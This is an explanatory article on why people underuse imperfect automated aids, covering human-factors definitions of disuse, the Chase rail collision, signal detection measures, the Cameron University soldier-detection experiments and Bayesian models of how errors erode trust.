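# Disuse of imperfect automation: why people reject aids that make errors, and when such aids are still worth using

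## What is disuse of automation, and how does it differ from sensible rejection?

Disuse of automation is the underuse of an automated aid when using it more would give better results. An automated aid gives a person a judgement, a warning or a draft and leaves the final decision to them. Examples include collision alarms in cockpits and software that marks suspicious patches on X-rays. All such aids make errors, and people who have watched one err often stop using it, even when it is right more often than they are. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, discuss it alongside use, misuse and abuse.

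One of the accidents they cite happened at Chase, Maryland, on 4 January 1987. Three coupled Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal and onto the track of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at 120 to 125 mph. The Amtrak engineer braked but could not stop in time, and sixteen people died. The freight locomotives had automatic cab signals, which repeat the trackside signals inside the cab, and a whistle to alert the crew. Somebody had muted the whistle on the lead unit. The cab signals should have turned restrictive 4,450 feet before the stop signal. At 64 mph, the locomotives' speed when the freight engineer finally braked, the crew would have had about 47 seconds of warning.

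The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988), gave two probable causes: marijuana had impaired the freight engineer, and neither the regulator nor the railways had ensured that every train on the line had automatic safety backups. The board listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor, along with a brakeman who did not watch the signals and a crew who skipped the required test of the cab signals. The accident is therefore an example of a disabled warning, but it does not prove that the disabling alone killed anyone, or show whether muting the whistle was foolish at the time. That depends on how often the whistle sounded when there was no danger, and how much real danger it caught that the crew would have missed.

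### Four terms, and who is to blame

Parasuraman and Riley define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the system or let its output replace their own judgement. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the operators, who are left to do whatever the machine does not.

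Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of misuse and disuse, the two failures on the operator's side. In the example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In the example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit. Disuse is typically much harder to see than misuse, because investigators look into a ship's grounding but usually not into a mill that runs somewhat worse than it could.

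According to Parasuraman and Riley, the common cause of disuse is false alarms, which they trace to how designers set the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to trigger an alarm. A low threshold catches nearly every real danger but produces many false alarms, and a high threshold does the reverse. Designers tend to choose a threshold without considering the base rate, or how often the danger occurs. When the danger is rare, most alarms from even a good detector with a low threshold will be false. Operators then learn to ignore the alarm or respond to it late, and some disable it.

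In a well-known case from aviation, US regulators required airlines to carry ground proximity warning systems from December 1975, after a run of crashes in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground. The first models relied only on the radio altimeter, which measures height above the terrain directly below, and they earned a reputation for false alarms, according to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

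This is why the scheme includes a fourth term, abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley argue can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator may silence an alarm because of earlier decisions by an engineer who wanted no misses, or by a manager who bought the system without asking what it would be like to work beside it all night. Managers can also rely too heavily on automation. The paper describes a transit railway whose policy of refusing drivers manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision. Calling something disuse therefore means that a person and an aid together did worse than they could have, without specifying whose fault that was.

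False alarms make disuse likely, but trust, mental workload and perceived risk also influence whether people turn automation on. Parasuraman and Riley warn that use is difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much. It is therefore hard to know which operators will disable an alarm, even one that is often wrong.

### Disuse is a comparison

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, describe a person choosing between doing a task by hand and handing it to a machine. Misuse and disuse are the two ways of choosing wrongly. The same psychologists helped to produce disuse in the laboratory, where people turned down an aid that performed better than they did. On this view, nobody can diagnose disuse from behaviour alone. For example, if a doctor overrode 40% of an aid's warnings, that was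 good practice if the doctor is right more often than the aid, or if those were the warnings that should have been overridden.

So every claim of disuse needs a benchmark, and several are possible. The least demanding is the person's accuracy without the aid. If people do no better with the aid than without it, the aid was wasted, though perhaps because it had nothing useful to add. A more demanding benchmark is the aid's accuracy alone. People who score below it would have done better by copying the aid every time. The most demanding is the best possible aided performance, the accuracy a person would reach by combining their own evidence with the aid's output in the statistically optimal way. This can be higher than the accuracy of either the person or the aid alone, because each may catch cases that the other gets wrong.

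Whether a refusal counts as disuse depends on the standard of comparison. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time might decline to use an aid that is right 93% of the time. That seems sensible if the radiologist is compared with the aid alone, but it may well be disuse when compared with the best combination of the two, because a slightly less accurate aid that makes different mistakes can still improve the radiologist's decisions.

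Leaving out the aid-alone benchmark can also lead a test to credit a person with the aid's performance. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which covers job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant. A candidate who pastes in the question and submits the reply may score as well as a skilled user. Their remedy is to estimate how often the assistant passes each question unaided before including that question in a test.

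A fair charge of disuse must meet two further conditions. First, it must concern a habit over many cases, judged by what the person could have known at the time. Someone who overrules an aid on good grounds and turns out to be wrong has been unlucky, so a single rejected warning that proved true (the kind of case that fills accident reports) is very weak evidence of disuse. Second, "better results" must mean results on some agreed measure. An aid might raise accuracy by one point but double the time each case takes, or it might cut misses, which do serious harm, while adding false alarms, which do little. Whether rejecting it is an error depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much the time matters. Much sensible rejection involves aids that work but whose benefits don't justify the trouble of using them.

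### Trust is an attitude, dependence is a behaviour

People who disuse an aid often do not trust it, but Lee and See distinguish trust from the behaviour of relying on an aid. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use "reliance" for letting the agent's output shape what one does. Researchers on alarms use "reliance" more narrowly, for refraining from action or checking while the aid is silent, and "compliance" for acting when the aid signals a problem. "Dependence" is the safer general word for both.

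Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person forms beliefs about the aid from experience and from what they hear about it. Those beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude helps to form an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators may also have to depend on automation whether or not they trust it, as the transit drivers did when their managers refused them manual control.

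Overconfidence can also lead people to disuse an aid, even when they trust it accurately. Suppose an operator correctly believes that an aid is right 93% of the time, but thinks their own judgement is right 96% of the time when the true figure is 84%. If the operator therefore leaves the aid switched off, that is disuse, even though they don't distrust the aid. The mistake is in perceived utility, which is how good a person thinks the aid is compared with their own unaided performance. Beck and colleagues list it, along with self-confidence in manual control, as a separate influence on the decision to use automation.

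When trust is the problem, Lee and See's terms calibration, resolution and specificity help describe what has gone wrong. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the aid barely changes the person's trust in it. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function. A navigator whose trust is highly specific can stop trusting the depth sounder and still trust the compass, while a colleague whose trust is less specific stops trusting all the equipment on the bridge.

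A questionnaire about trust cannot establish disuse, because that requires a record of what people did and some way to score it.

### Scoring a detector

Most of the research uses tasks in which something is either present or absent, such as a tumour, a camouflaged soldier or another aircraft on a collision course. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such tasks, that thing is the signal and everything else is noise. Each judgement has one of four outcomes. If the signal is present, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. If the signal is absent, reporting it is a false alarm and reporting nothing is a correct rejection.

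Here is how an imaginary but quite capable aid might do on 1,000 cases, half of which contain a signal:

| | Signal present (500) | Signal absent (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid reports a signal | 467 hits | 33 false alarms |
| Aid reports nothing | 33 misses | 467 correct rejections |

The aid's reliability is the share of cases it gets right, here 934 out of 1,000, or about 93%. Its hit rate is 467/500, about 0.933, and its false alarm rate is 33/500, about 0.067. (Both rates have their own column as the denominator, which is easy to forget.)

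Reliability is a natural measure and can be a treacherous one. If only one case in a hundred contains a signal, a dead alarm with its wires cut is right 99% of the time. To avoid rewarding it, signal detection theory splits performance into two parts. The theory assumes that each case gives the detector some quantity of evidence, that signals yield more of it on average than noise, and that the two sets of values form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. When the curves have equal spread, the two rates are enough to compute it:

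d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.933) is about 1.5 and z(0.067) is about −1.5. The aid in the table has a d' of 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. A detector that guesses and the dead alarm both have a d' of 0, because their hit rates equal their false alarm rates. A person who is right 84% of the time, with no bias toward either answer, has a d' of about 2.

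The other part is the response criterion, the amount of evidence the detector requires before it reports a signal. The aid in the table has an unbiased criterion, halfway between the two curves, so its misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Lowering the criterion by half a standard deviation, with everything else unchanged, raises the hit rate to 0.977 and the false alarm rate to 0.159. Misses fall from 33 to about 11, but the person using the aid hears more than twice as many false alarms, about 79 instead of 33. The aid's sensitivity, its ability to tell signal from noise, is the same as before, because z(0.977) is 2 and z(0.159) is −1, so d' is still 3.

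Parasuraman and Riley accuse designers of setting this trade-off carelessly. The same arithmetic applies to a person working alone or with an aid, so the aid, the person and the pair can all be compared on one scale.

### Two error rates

Disuse and misuse both lower the accuracy of a person working with an aid, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish them. Splitting the cases by whether the aid was right separates them. The person's error rate when the aid was right measures disuse, because those errors went against good advice, and the error rate when the aid was wrong measures misuse.

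Three imaginary people each judge 1,000 cases with access to the aid, which is right 93% of the time. Each person would be right 84% of the time alone. This example assumes that the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for a person than the rest.

| | Errors when the aid is right (933 cases) | Errors when the aid is wrong (67 cases) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 149 (16%) | 11 (16%) | 160 |
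| Copies the aid | 0 (0%) | 67 (100%) | 67 |
| Usually follows it, sometimes overrules it | 56 (6%) | 40 (60%) | 96 |

In the last row, the person follows bad advice 60% of the time and rejects good advice only 6% of the time. Yet rejecting good advice causes 56 of the 96 errors, and following bad advice causes only 40, because the aid is right so much more often than it is wrong. With a reliable aid, a small rate of disuse can cause more errors than a large rate of misuse.

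The rates need benchmarks. Of the 40 errors this person made on cases the aid got wrong, they would have made 11 without help, so the aid's mistakes account for the other 29. On the cases it got right, the aid prevented 93 of the 149 errors the person would have made alone. The right target for either rate is not quite zero, because even someone who combined the evidence perfectly would sometimes overrule a correct aid when their own evidence pointed strongly the other way.

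Relying on the aid more lowers a person's disuse rate but raises their misuse rate, and relying on it less does the opposite. Neither change requires the person to get better at using the aid. To lower both rates at once, they have to get better at telling the aid's good advice from its bad advice, which is itself a detection task.

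## What happened when people were offered an aid better than themselves?

The best-known laboratory demonstrations of disuse are a series of experiments that the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and several colleagues ran at Cameron University in Lawton, Oklahoma, and reported between 1999 and 2003. One colleague, Linda Pierce, worked for the US Army Research Laboratory at nearby Fort Sill. The Army had a practical interest in the results because it was giving soldiers automated aids on the assumption that a person and an aid together do better than either alone. Yet some Gulf War soldiers said in interviews that they had turned their automated systems off.

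### The task

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure that most of the experiments shared. Students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill. About half of the slides contained one soldier in camouflage, who was easy to find in some and hard to find in others. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second. The student then answered "present" or "absent", with no time limit, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

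The aid was a "contrast detector". The experimenters told the students that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If it found them, the word "present" appeared with a red circle, and if not, the word "absent" appeared with a green one. They also told the students that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious mistakes. Because half the slides contained a soldier and both mistakes counted the same, the number of errors is a fair measure of how well a student or a detector did. Someone guessing would make about 100 errors in 200 slides.

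The experimenters also showed the detector's answer either before or after the student responded, and the two arrangements produced very different results.

### What the students expected

In one experiment, the researchers asked students for predictions before the work began. They told half the students that the contrast detector would help them, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's answers. Both halves were told that their aid was not perfect. On average, students predicted that the detector would make 14.19 errors on the 200 slides (about 93% correct) and that the human helper would make 46.17 (about 77% correct).

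The students expected more than three times as many errors from a fellow student as from a machine they had never seen working. Earlier researchers had reported that people start out with a low opinion of automation, but these students did not. An initial prejudice against machines is therefore a poor explanation for why others in the same series later rejected the detector.

### The choice about payment

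In the experiments that produced disuse, the students answered each slide and rated their confidence before seeing the detector's answer. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The experimenters then offered every student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Each student had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count, and to explain the choice in writing.

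This is a cleaner test of disuse than is possible in most real workplaces. The students gave their answers before seeing the detector's output, so it could not have influenced them. They also had to choose either all of their own answers or all of the detector's, so they could not do better by combining the two. The better choice therefore depended only on whether the student or the detector had made fewer errors.

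Of the students who had learned that the detector performed far better than they did, 81% chose to be judged on their own answers.

Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck found a similar result in a separate experiment in 1999. Students learned that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, and 67% still chose to ignore its decisions.

Turning down the better aid cost students little. If a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the detector made 20, then on ten random slides the student's own answers would earn $4.00 on average and the detector's $4.50. The difference was about 50 cents' worth of cafeteria food, and with only ten slides drawn, luck could easily erase it. Rejecting the detector was still the worse choice, but students had little reason to think hard about it.

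Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) gave the full account of this work in *Human Factors*, reporting three experiments with nearly 275 students. They found that the students were generally biased towards relying on themselves. The students rated the automated aid more favourably than the human one, but in their choices they were more likely to disuse the automated aid. To explain this discrepancy, the group proposed that people hold a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines work almost without error.

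### The reasons they gave

The written explanations show that people who made the same choice had quite different reasons for it. In one experiment, 23% of the students justified their disuse of the detector by writing that they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

Other students had learned that the detector made about as many errors as they did. Of these, 71% explained that they would earn no more by choosing it. They were right, and relying on themselves was not disuse, since they lost nothing by it. But they would have lost nothing by choosing the detector either, so their explanation doesn't account for why they preferred themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself preserves an illusion of control, which people sometimes behave illogically to keep. This is plausible, though it rests on research into other kinds of decision.

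Some students felt they should be judged on their own work. One wrote that this seemed more "fair", and another that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Such reasons were much more common among students with a human helper (24 of 55) than among those with the detector (9 of 54). Presumably it feels worse to collect coupons for another student's work than for a computer's.

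Beck and colleagues later sorted the causes of misuse and disuse into three kinds of error. An operator makes a recognition error by failing to notice that both the automated and the manual option are available. An appraisal error is a wrong estimate of how good the options are. In an action error, the operator knows which option has the lower expected outcome and picks it anyway. Recognition errors can't explain the payment results, because the experimenters had shown the students both options. Students who had just seen the error counts and still trusted their own answers more were probably making an appraisal error. Those who wanted to earn their coupons fairly were making an action error, if choosing for that reason counts as an error.

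It may not have been one. A student who gives up 50 cents to be paid for their own work has lost some coupons and kept something they evidently cared about more. A scruple like that has little place in a cockpit, where the passengers would hardly mind whether the pilot deserved the credit for a safe landing. To that extent, the 81% figure may overstate how much disuse to expect when somebody else bears the cost of a wrong decision. But only one in six students with the detector mentioned moral obligation, so scruples are unlikely to account for most of the result. (People's explanations of their own choices are not always accurate, of course, and these students wrote theirs after choosing.)

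Better information about the detector could correct an appraisal error, but it would not change the choice of a student who already believed that the detector was better and did not want to profit from it.

### When the advice came first

The same group also ran the task in the reverse order, showing the detector's answer before the student responded. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports on 91 students who each viewed 226 slides, some without an aid and the others with a detector that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The group split the students' answers to the slides by whether the detector had been right, as this version had no single choice at the end that decided the outcome.

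The students' error rate was 0.13 when the detector was right and 0.27 when it was wrong. If the students had ignored the detector, the two rates should have been about the same, unless the slides it got wrong were also harder for people. The researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse, regardless of the detector's reliability.

The students also did not depend more on the better detectors. This may be the oddest finding in the series, since a detector that is right 60% of the time is only a little better than a coin flip. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the students were told early on how reliable the detectors were, and that feedback after every slide might have had more effect.

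"More prevalent" refers to the rates, not to the number of errors. The table below applies the two rates to 200 slides at each level of reliability. It is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the same rates held for every detector and treats them as ordinary proportions. The group actually derived them from a signal detection measure (one minus the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms).

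| Detector's reliability | Student errors when the detector is right | Student errors when the detector is wrong | All student errors | Errors from always copying the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.4 | 5.4 | 28.8 | 20 |
| 75% | 19.5 | 13.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 60% | 15.6 | 21.6 | 37.2 | 80 |

With the 90% detector, errors that contradict correct advice outnumber errors that agree with wrong advice by more than four to one, and the students would have done better to copy the detector every time. With the 60% detector, errors that agree with wrong advice are more common, but the students do far better than the detector alone. The two kinds of error are equally common when the detector is right about two thirds of the time. So people may underuse a good aid even in an experiment where "misuse prevailed."

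Students who saw the advice before answering let it sway them even when it was poor, while those who saw it afterwards mostly rejected it even when it was much better than their own judgement. The group attributes this difference to automation bias, a term the psychologists Mosier and Skitka coined for using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. A student who has seen a hillside for less than a second has only a faint memory of it, so the word "present" is an easy substitute. Once the student has answered "absent", they can no longer use the word as a shortcut, and it only contradicts their answer.

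This explanation may well be right, but the comparison cannot establish it. Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies, and those studies differed in more than the timing of the advice. In one arrangement, the students made about 200 small decisions and could rely on the detector when unsure and overrule it when confident. In the other, they made a single choice between themselves and the machine, with money and perhaps some pride at stake. The same person could easily follow a detector's advice on dozens of doubtful slides and then insist on being judged by their own answers. To separate the two influences, an experiment would have to vary the timing of the advice and the kind of decision independently.

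### Seeing the detector fail, and learning why

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the last three studies in the series, which looked directly at trust, again with Cameron students and the Fort Sill slides. The students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors.

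The earlier predictions suggest that this could happen because students compare the detector's errors with the number they expected from a machine, rather than with their own. A detector that is right 90% of the time will make 20 errors in 200 slides. That will disappoint a student who expected about 14, even though the student might make 40.

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises a further result from the 2003 paper that fits this account. Students with no experience of the detector tended to trust it, which led to misuse when it was worse than they were. Students who had worked with it trusted it less, and disused it even when it was better. But disuse disappeared when the experimenters gave students continuous feedback comparing the detector's performance with their own, without revealing its answers on particular slides. These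 students presumably knew from the feedback that the detector made errors, but they had never seen it report a soldier on a slide that had none.

The 81% who preferred their own answers, by contrast, had seen the detector's answer to every slide and received the totals only when they had finished. But in an experiment that Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce reported in 2000, telling students about the detector's superior performance reduced disuse, whether they were told after each slide, at the end or both. The 81% is therefore a result for one way of presenting the facts, and other ways give lower figures.

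When the experimenters in the 2003 studies told students why the detector might err, the students trusted it and relied on it more, despite the errors they had seen. The detector was supposed to look for human-like contrasts, so it might sometimes respond to a shadow or a tree stump. A student who knows this can see a false alarm as a limitation of the method, and has less reason to doubt the detector's other reports.

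The explanation also increased trust and dependence when the trust was unwarranted. This makes sense, because knowing why a detector makes errors doesn't reveal how many it makes. Shadows might fool a good detector on 20 slides in 200 and a bad one on 80, and the explanation would be equally true of both. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation raised the level of trust without improving its resolution. People who depend more on every detector should disuse the good ones less and misuse the bad ones more. An explanation could work better if it helped people recognise when the aid was likely to be wrong, for instance by prompting them to check for shadows before accepting a "present", but students who had three quarters of a second to look at a slide had little chance to check anything.

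Later experiments found mixed effects from such information. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), some participants learned the false alarm rate of an automated target recognition system they had not used before. Those who learned it trusted the system more, but trust was no lower when the rate was high than when it was low. This is partly reasonable, because the two versions had the same overall reliability and sensitivity. Still, knowing the rate should change how people treat an alarm from each version, and a general rise in trust does not accomplish this.

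Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested explanations of individual outputs. Participants had to work out which of six simulated ships was behaving in a hostile way. An accurate but imperfect aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half of the participants also saw an explanation of the choice. Participants often complied with the aid, which made them faster and more accurate, although their detection was still below what was possible. The explanation made little difference to any aspect of performance. This is consistent with the 2003 result, because the explanation justified a particular recommendation, whereas the Cameron students learned about a weakness in the detector. People who already follow an aid's advice fairly often also have less trust to regain.

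### Students, coupons and one kind of picture

The participants in the experiments from 1999 to 2003 were college students, mostly from one university, who looked for a soldier in brief views of one landscape. They had no training as observers and little at stake.

It is unclear whether higher stakes would increase or reduce disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that large rewards and penalties make people put more effort into doing a task themselves and so rely less on automation. By this reasoning, disuse might be a bigger problem in combat than in the laboratory, and they cite the Gulf War soldiers in support. But in the same discussion they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. They acknowledge that none of those experiments varied the stakes, so neither prediction has been tested.

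There has been some small-scale work with soldiers. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police fired live ammunition in several scenarios while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision. Their rifles had an identification system that was either 60% or 100% reliable. The system's reliability had a significant effect, whereas the Cameron students had depended on good and bad detectors alike. Twelve people are too few to settle much, and a perfect aid is much easier to tell from a poor one than a 90% reliable aid is.

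There is better evidence of disuse in other tasks. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, had people judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the cases correctly, better than they did themselves, but they neglected it and were overconfident in their own judgement. This supports the Cameron group's claim that an aid's perceived utility depends on how highly people rate themselves, as well as on the aid's errors.

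It is less clear whether people reject an aid more because it is a machine. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and found high disuse of both. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, used a simulated search of an office building. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. This conflicts with the 2002 finding that students disused automated aids more than human ones. The bias towards oneself has reappeared in other tasks, but the extra disuse of automated aids may depend on the setting.

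People can use an imperfect aid much better than the Cameron students did. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues ran three experiments in which they told participants an algorithm's accuracy and gave them training and summary feedback so that they could judge their own skill. The participants ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when it was harder, which is a sensible way to use an imperfect aid. The Cameron students could not use the detector this way when they were offered cafeteria coupons, because they had to take all of its answers or none.

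## Why does an error cost an aid so much trust?

The students at Cameron University trusted the contrast detector until they saw it make errors. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because each error is evidence that an aid is less accurate than its user had assumed. It is harder to explain why people lose so much trust that they reject an aid that still outperforms them. Psychologists have suggested that people expect machines to be almost perfect, overrate their own ability, take a mistake on an easy case as a sign that the aid is unreliable in general, and want control over decisions they will have to answer for.

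### How much trust an error should cost

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a benchmark. Suppose a user's initial expectation of an aid carries as much weight as 14 past cases, 13 right and 1 wrong (a Beta(13,1) prior). The user then expects the aid to be right 13/14 of the time, or about 93%, which is also what the Cameron students predicted for the detector.

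The aid then makes 3 errors in 10 trials. The user adds these real cases to the imaginary ones:

expected accuracy = (13 + 7) / (14 + 10) = 20/24 ≈ 83%

If the user is right 80% of the time without help, the aid is still the better choice, so its errors alone do not justify dropping it. But a fourth error would have lowered its expected accuracy to 19/24, or 79%, and even with three, there is about a 30% chance that its true accuracy is below 80%.

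The result also depends on how firmly the user held the original expectation. If the 93% was based on the equivalent of 140 cases instead of 14, the user should still expect 91% after the same three errors. If it was little more than a guess, equivalent to 1.4 cases, the user should now expect 73% and would be right to prefer their own judgement. So we can't call a fall in trust excessive without knowing how much evidence the person thought they had beforehand.

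Bayes' rule also predicts that errors will change trust more than successes do when people already expect an aid to be highly accurate. For a user with the Beta(13,1) prior, one correct answer should raise the expected accuracy from 92.9% to 93.3%, while one error should lower it to 86.7%, a change 13 times as large. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people supervising a simulated process with an aid that identified faults, and found that the aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. This difference need not reflect a bias against the machine.

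*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's actual revisions with this benchmark. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. At the start of each task, the researchers also asked participants what they would think after one correct answer and after one error, to learn how firmly they held their initial beliefs.

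Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A user who did the same in the earlier example would lower their estimate from 93% to about 88% instead of 83%, which makes dropping the aid even harder to justify. These participants estimated a percentage after every trial, which may have made them more methodical than someone whose alarm keeps going off at night. Still, the result counts against any theory that people simply overreact to errors.

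### Expecting a machine to be perfect

The best-known explanation is the perfect automation schema that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed. A schema is a mental template of how something normally behaves. If people expect a machine to perform almost perfectly, an error conflicts with that expectation, so they notice the error, remember it and give it too much weight. The Cameron students' 93% prediction supports the idea that people expect near-perfect performance.

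High expectations alone cannot explain the rest. Suppose a second user starts with a Beta(11,3) prior and so expects 79% accuracy. After the same 3 errors in 10 trials, this user should expect 75%, while the user who began at 93% should expect 83%. The first user has lost more trust but should still trust the aid more than the second does. If the first user ends up trusting it less, the errors must have reduced trust by more than this updating predicts.

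An error may reduce trust so much because it changes what kind of machine people think they have. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an earlier questionnaire that measures two kinds of belief about automation. "High expectations" is the belief that automation performs very well, and "all-or-none beliefs" are beliefs that it either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two barely correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

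A user with an all-or-none belief about an aid can lose most of their trust in it after one error. Suppose they think that the aid is either working, and right 99% of the time, or broken, and right 50% of the time. They are 90% sure that it works, so they expect it to be right 94% of the time. A working aid errs on 1% of cases and a broken one on 50%, so a single error cuts the probability that the aid works from 90% to 15%, and the expected accuracy falls to 57%. The user has followed Bayes' rule exactly but has still gone badly wrong, because they never considered that a working aid might be right only 85% of the time. Five correct answers in a row would bring the expected accuracy back to 91%, but a user who has switched the aid off will not see them.

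This version of the schema is more convincing than the original, but the evidence for it comes from a questionnaire whose items have correlated poorly with one another. There is also evidence against the schema in general. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments with about 270 to 280 people each. Participants assessed loan applications, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, or judged how reactive the containers in a simulated chemical plant were. They received recommendations from what they believed was an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert, and then made the final decision. Half saw the adviser make one obvious error, which left it 90% reliable, and the other half saw no errors.

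The error lowered participants' ratings of the adviser's reliability in all three tasks, but only slightly in the loan task, where the average rating was 86% among those who saw no error and 83% among those who saw one. The schema predicts that people will rate machines as more reliable than a human expert, but participants did not do so in the loan task. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people may have an "imperfect automation schema" instead.

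The participants behind the 86% figure had seen the aid perform perfectly. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, and suggests that the perfect automation schema may be responsible. That can't be the whole explanation if people also underestimate an aid they have never seen fail. The participants' caution was partly sensible, since an aid that is right 90% of the time would get ten cases in a row right about a third of the time. So some of the mistrust that researchers measure after an error may have been there before it.

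### Comparing the aid with oneself

Perceived utility, a user's opinion of the aid relative to themselves, can be wrong because they misjudge either the aid or themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues cite evidence from social psychology that people overrate themselves. For example, people exaggerate their contribution to group work and overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time.

Suppose the user who is right 80% of the time believes they are right 90% of the time. With the Beta(13,1) prior, this user would keep the aid after one error in ten trials, when its expected accuracy is 92%, but drop it after two, when its expected accuracy is 87.5%. If they knew their true accuracy, they would keep the aid even after three errors. They reject it too early because overestimating their own accuracy makes them hold the aid to too high a standard.

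The idea that people weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves grew out of research on simulated pasteurisation plants. Bonnie Muir, who began this work in the 1980s, drew on theories of trust between people to propose that people trust automation if it is predictable and dependable and they have faith that it will cope with situations they have not yet seen. She also predicted that trust would fall rapidly after a failure and recover slowly while the system worked without errors.

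Muir and Neville Moray tested parts of this theory in experiments published in 1996. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced that trust significantly, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. This is good evidence that people react to an error as information about the machine, as well as to the harm it does. The theory's account of how trust develops has held up less well. Muir and Moray found that trust began with faith, but in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

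John Lee and Moray, in studies from 1992 and 1994, looked at what operators did as well as what they felt. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, and participants could easily switch each one between manual and automatic control. One subsystem failed from time to time. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

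As the idea of perceived utility predicts, people's use of the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves. But once they had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they usually left it there for the rest of the session, even after failures. Some people preferred manual control throughout and others preferred automation. These findings don't fit a simple account in which an error lowers trust and the person then stops using the machine.

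Part of the explanation may be that the faults occurred under both manual and automatic control, so an operator who noticed this had little reason to switch. The inertia can still prolong disuse, because someone who runs a subsystem by hand doesn't see how the automation would have performed, and a poor opinion of it can last long after it has stopped being true.

Biswas and colleagues provide more recent evidence that people compare the aid with themselves. They measured participants' beliefs and choices in every trial. The odds that participants would let the AI answer were about 21% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in themselves was ten points higher, with their estimate of the AI held constant. They conclude that beliefs about the AI mattered more, but the two effects are close enough in size to be consistent with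 a rough comparison between the machine and oneself.

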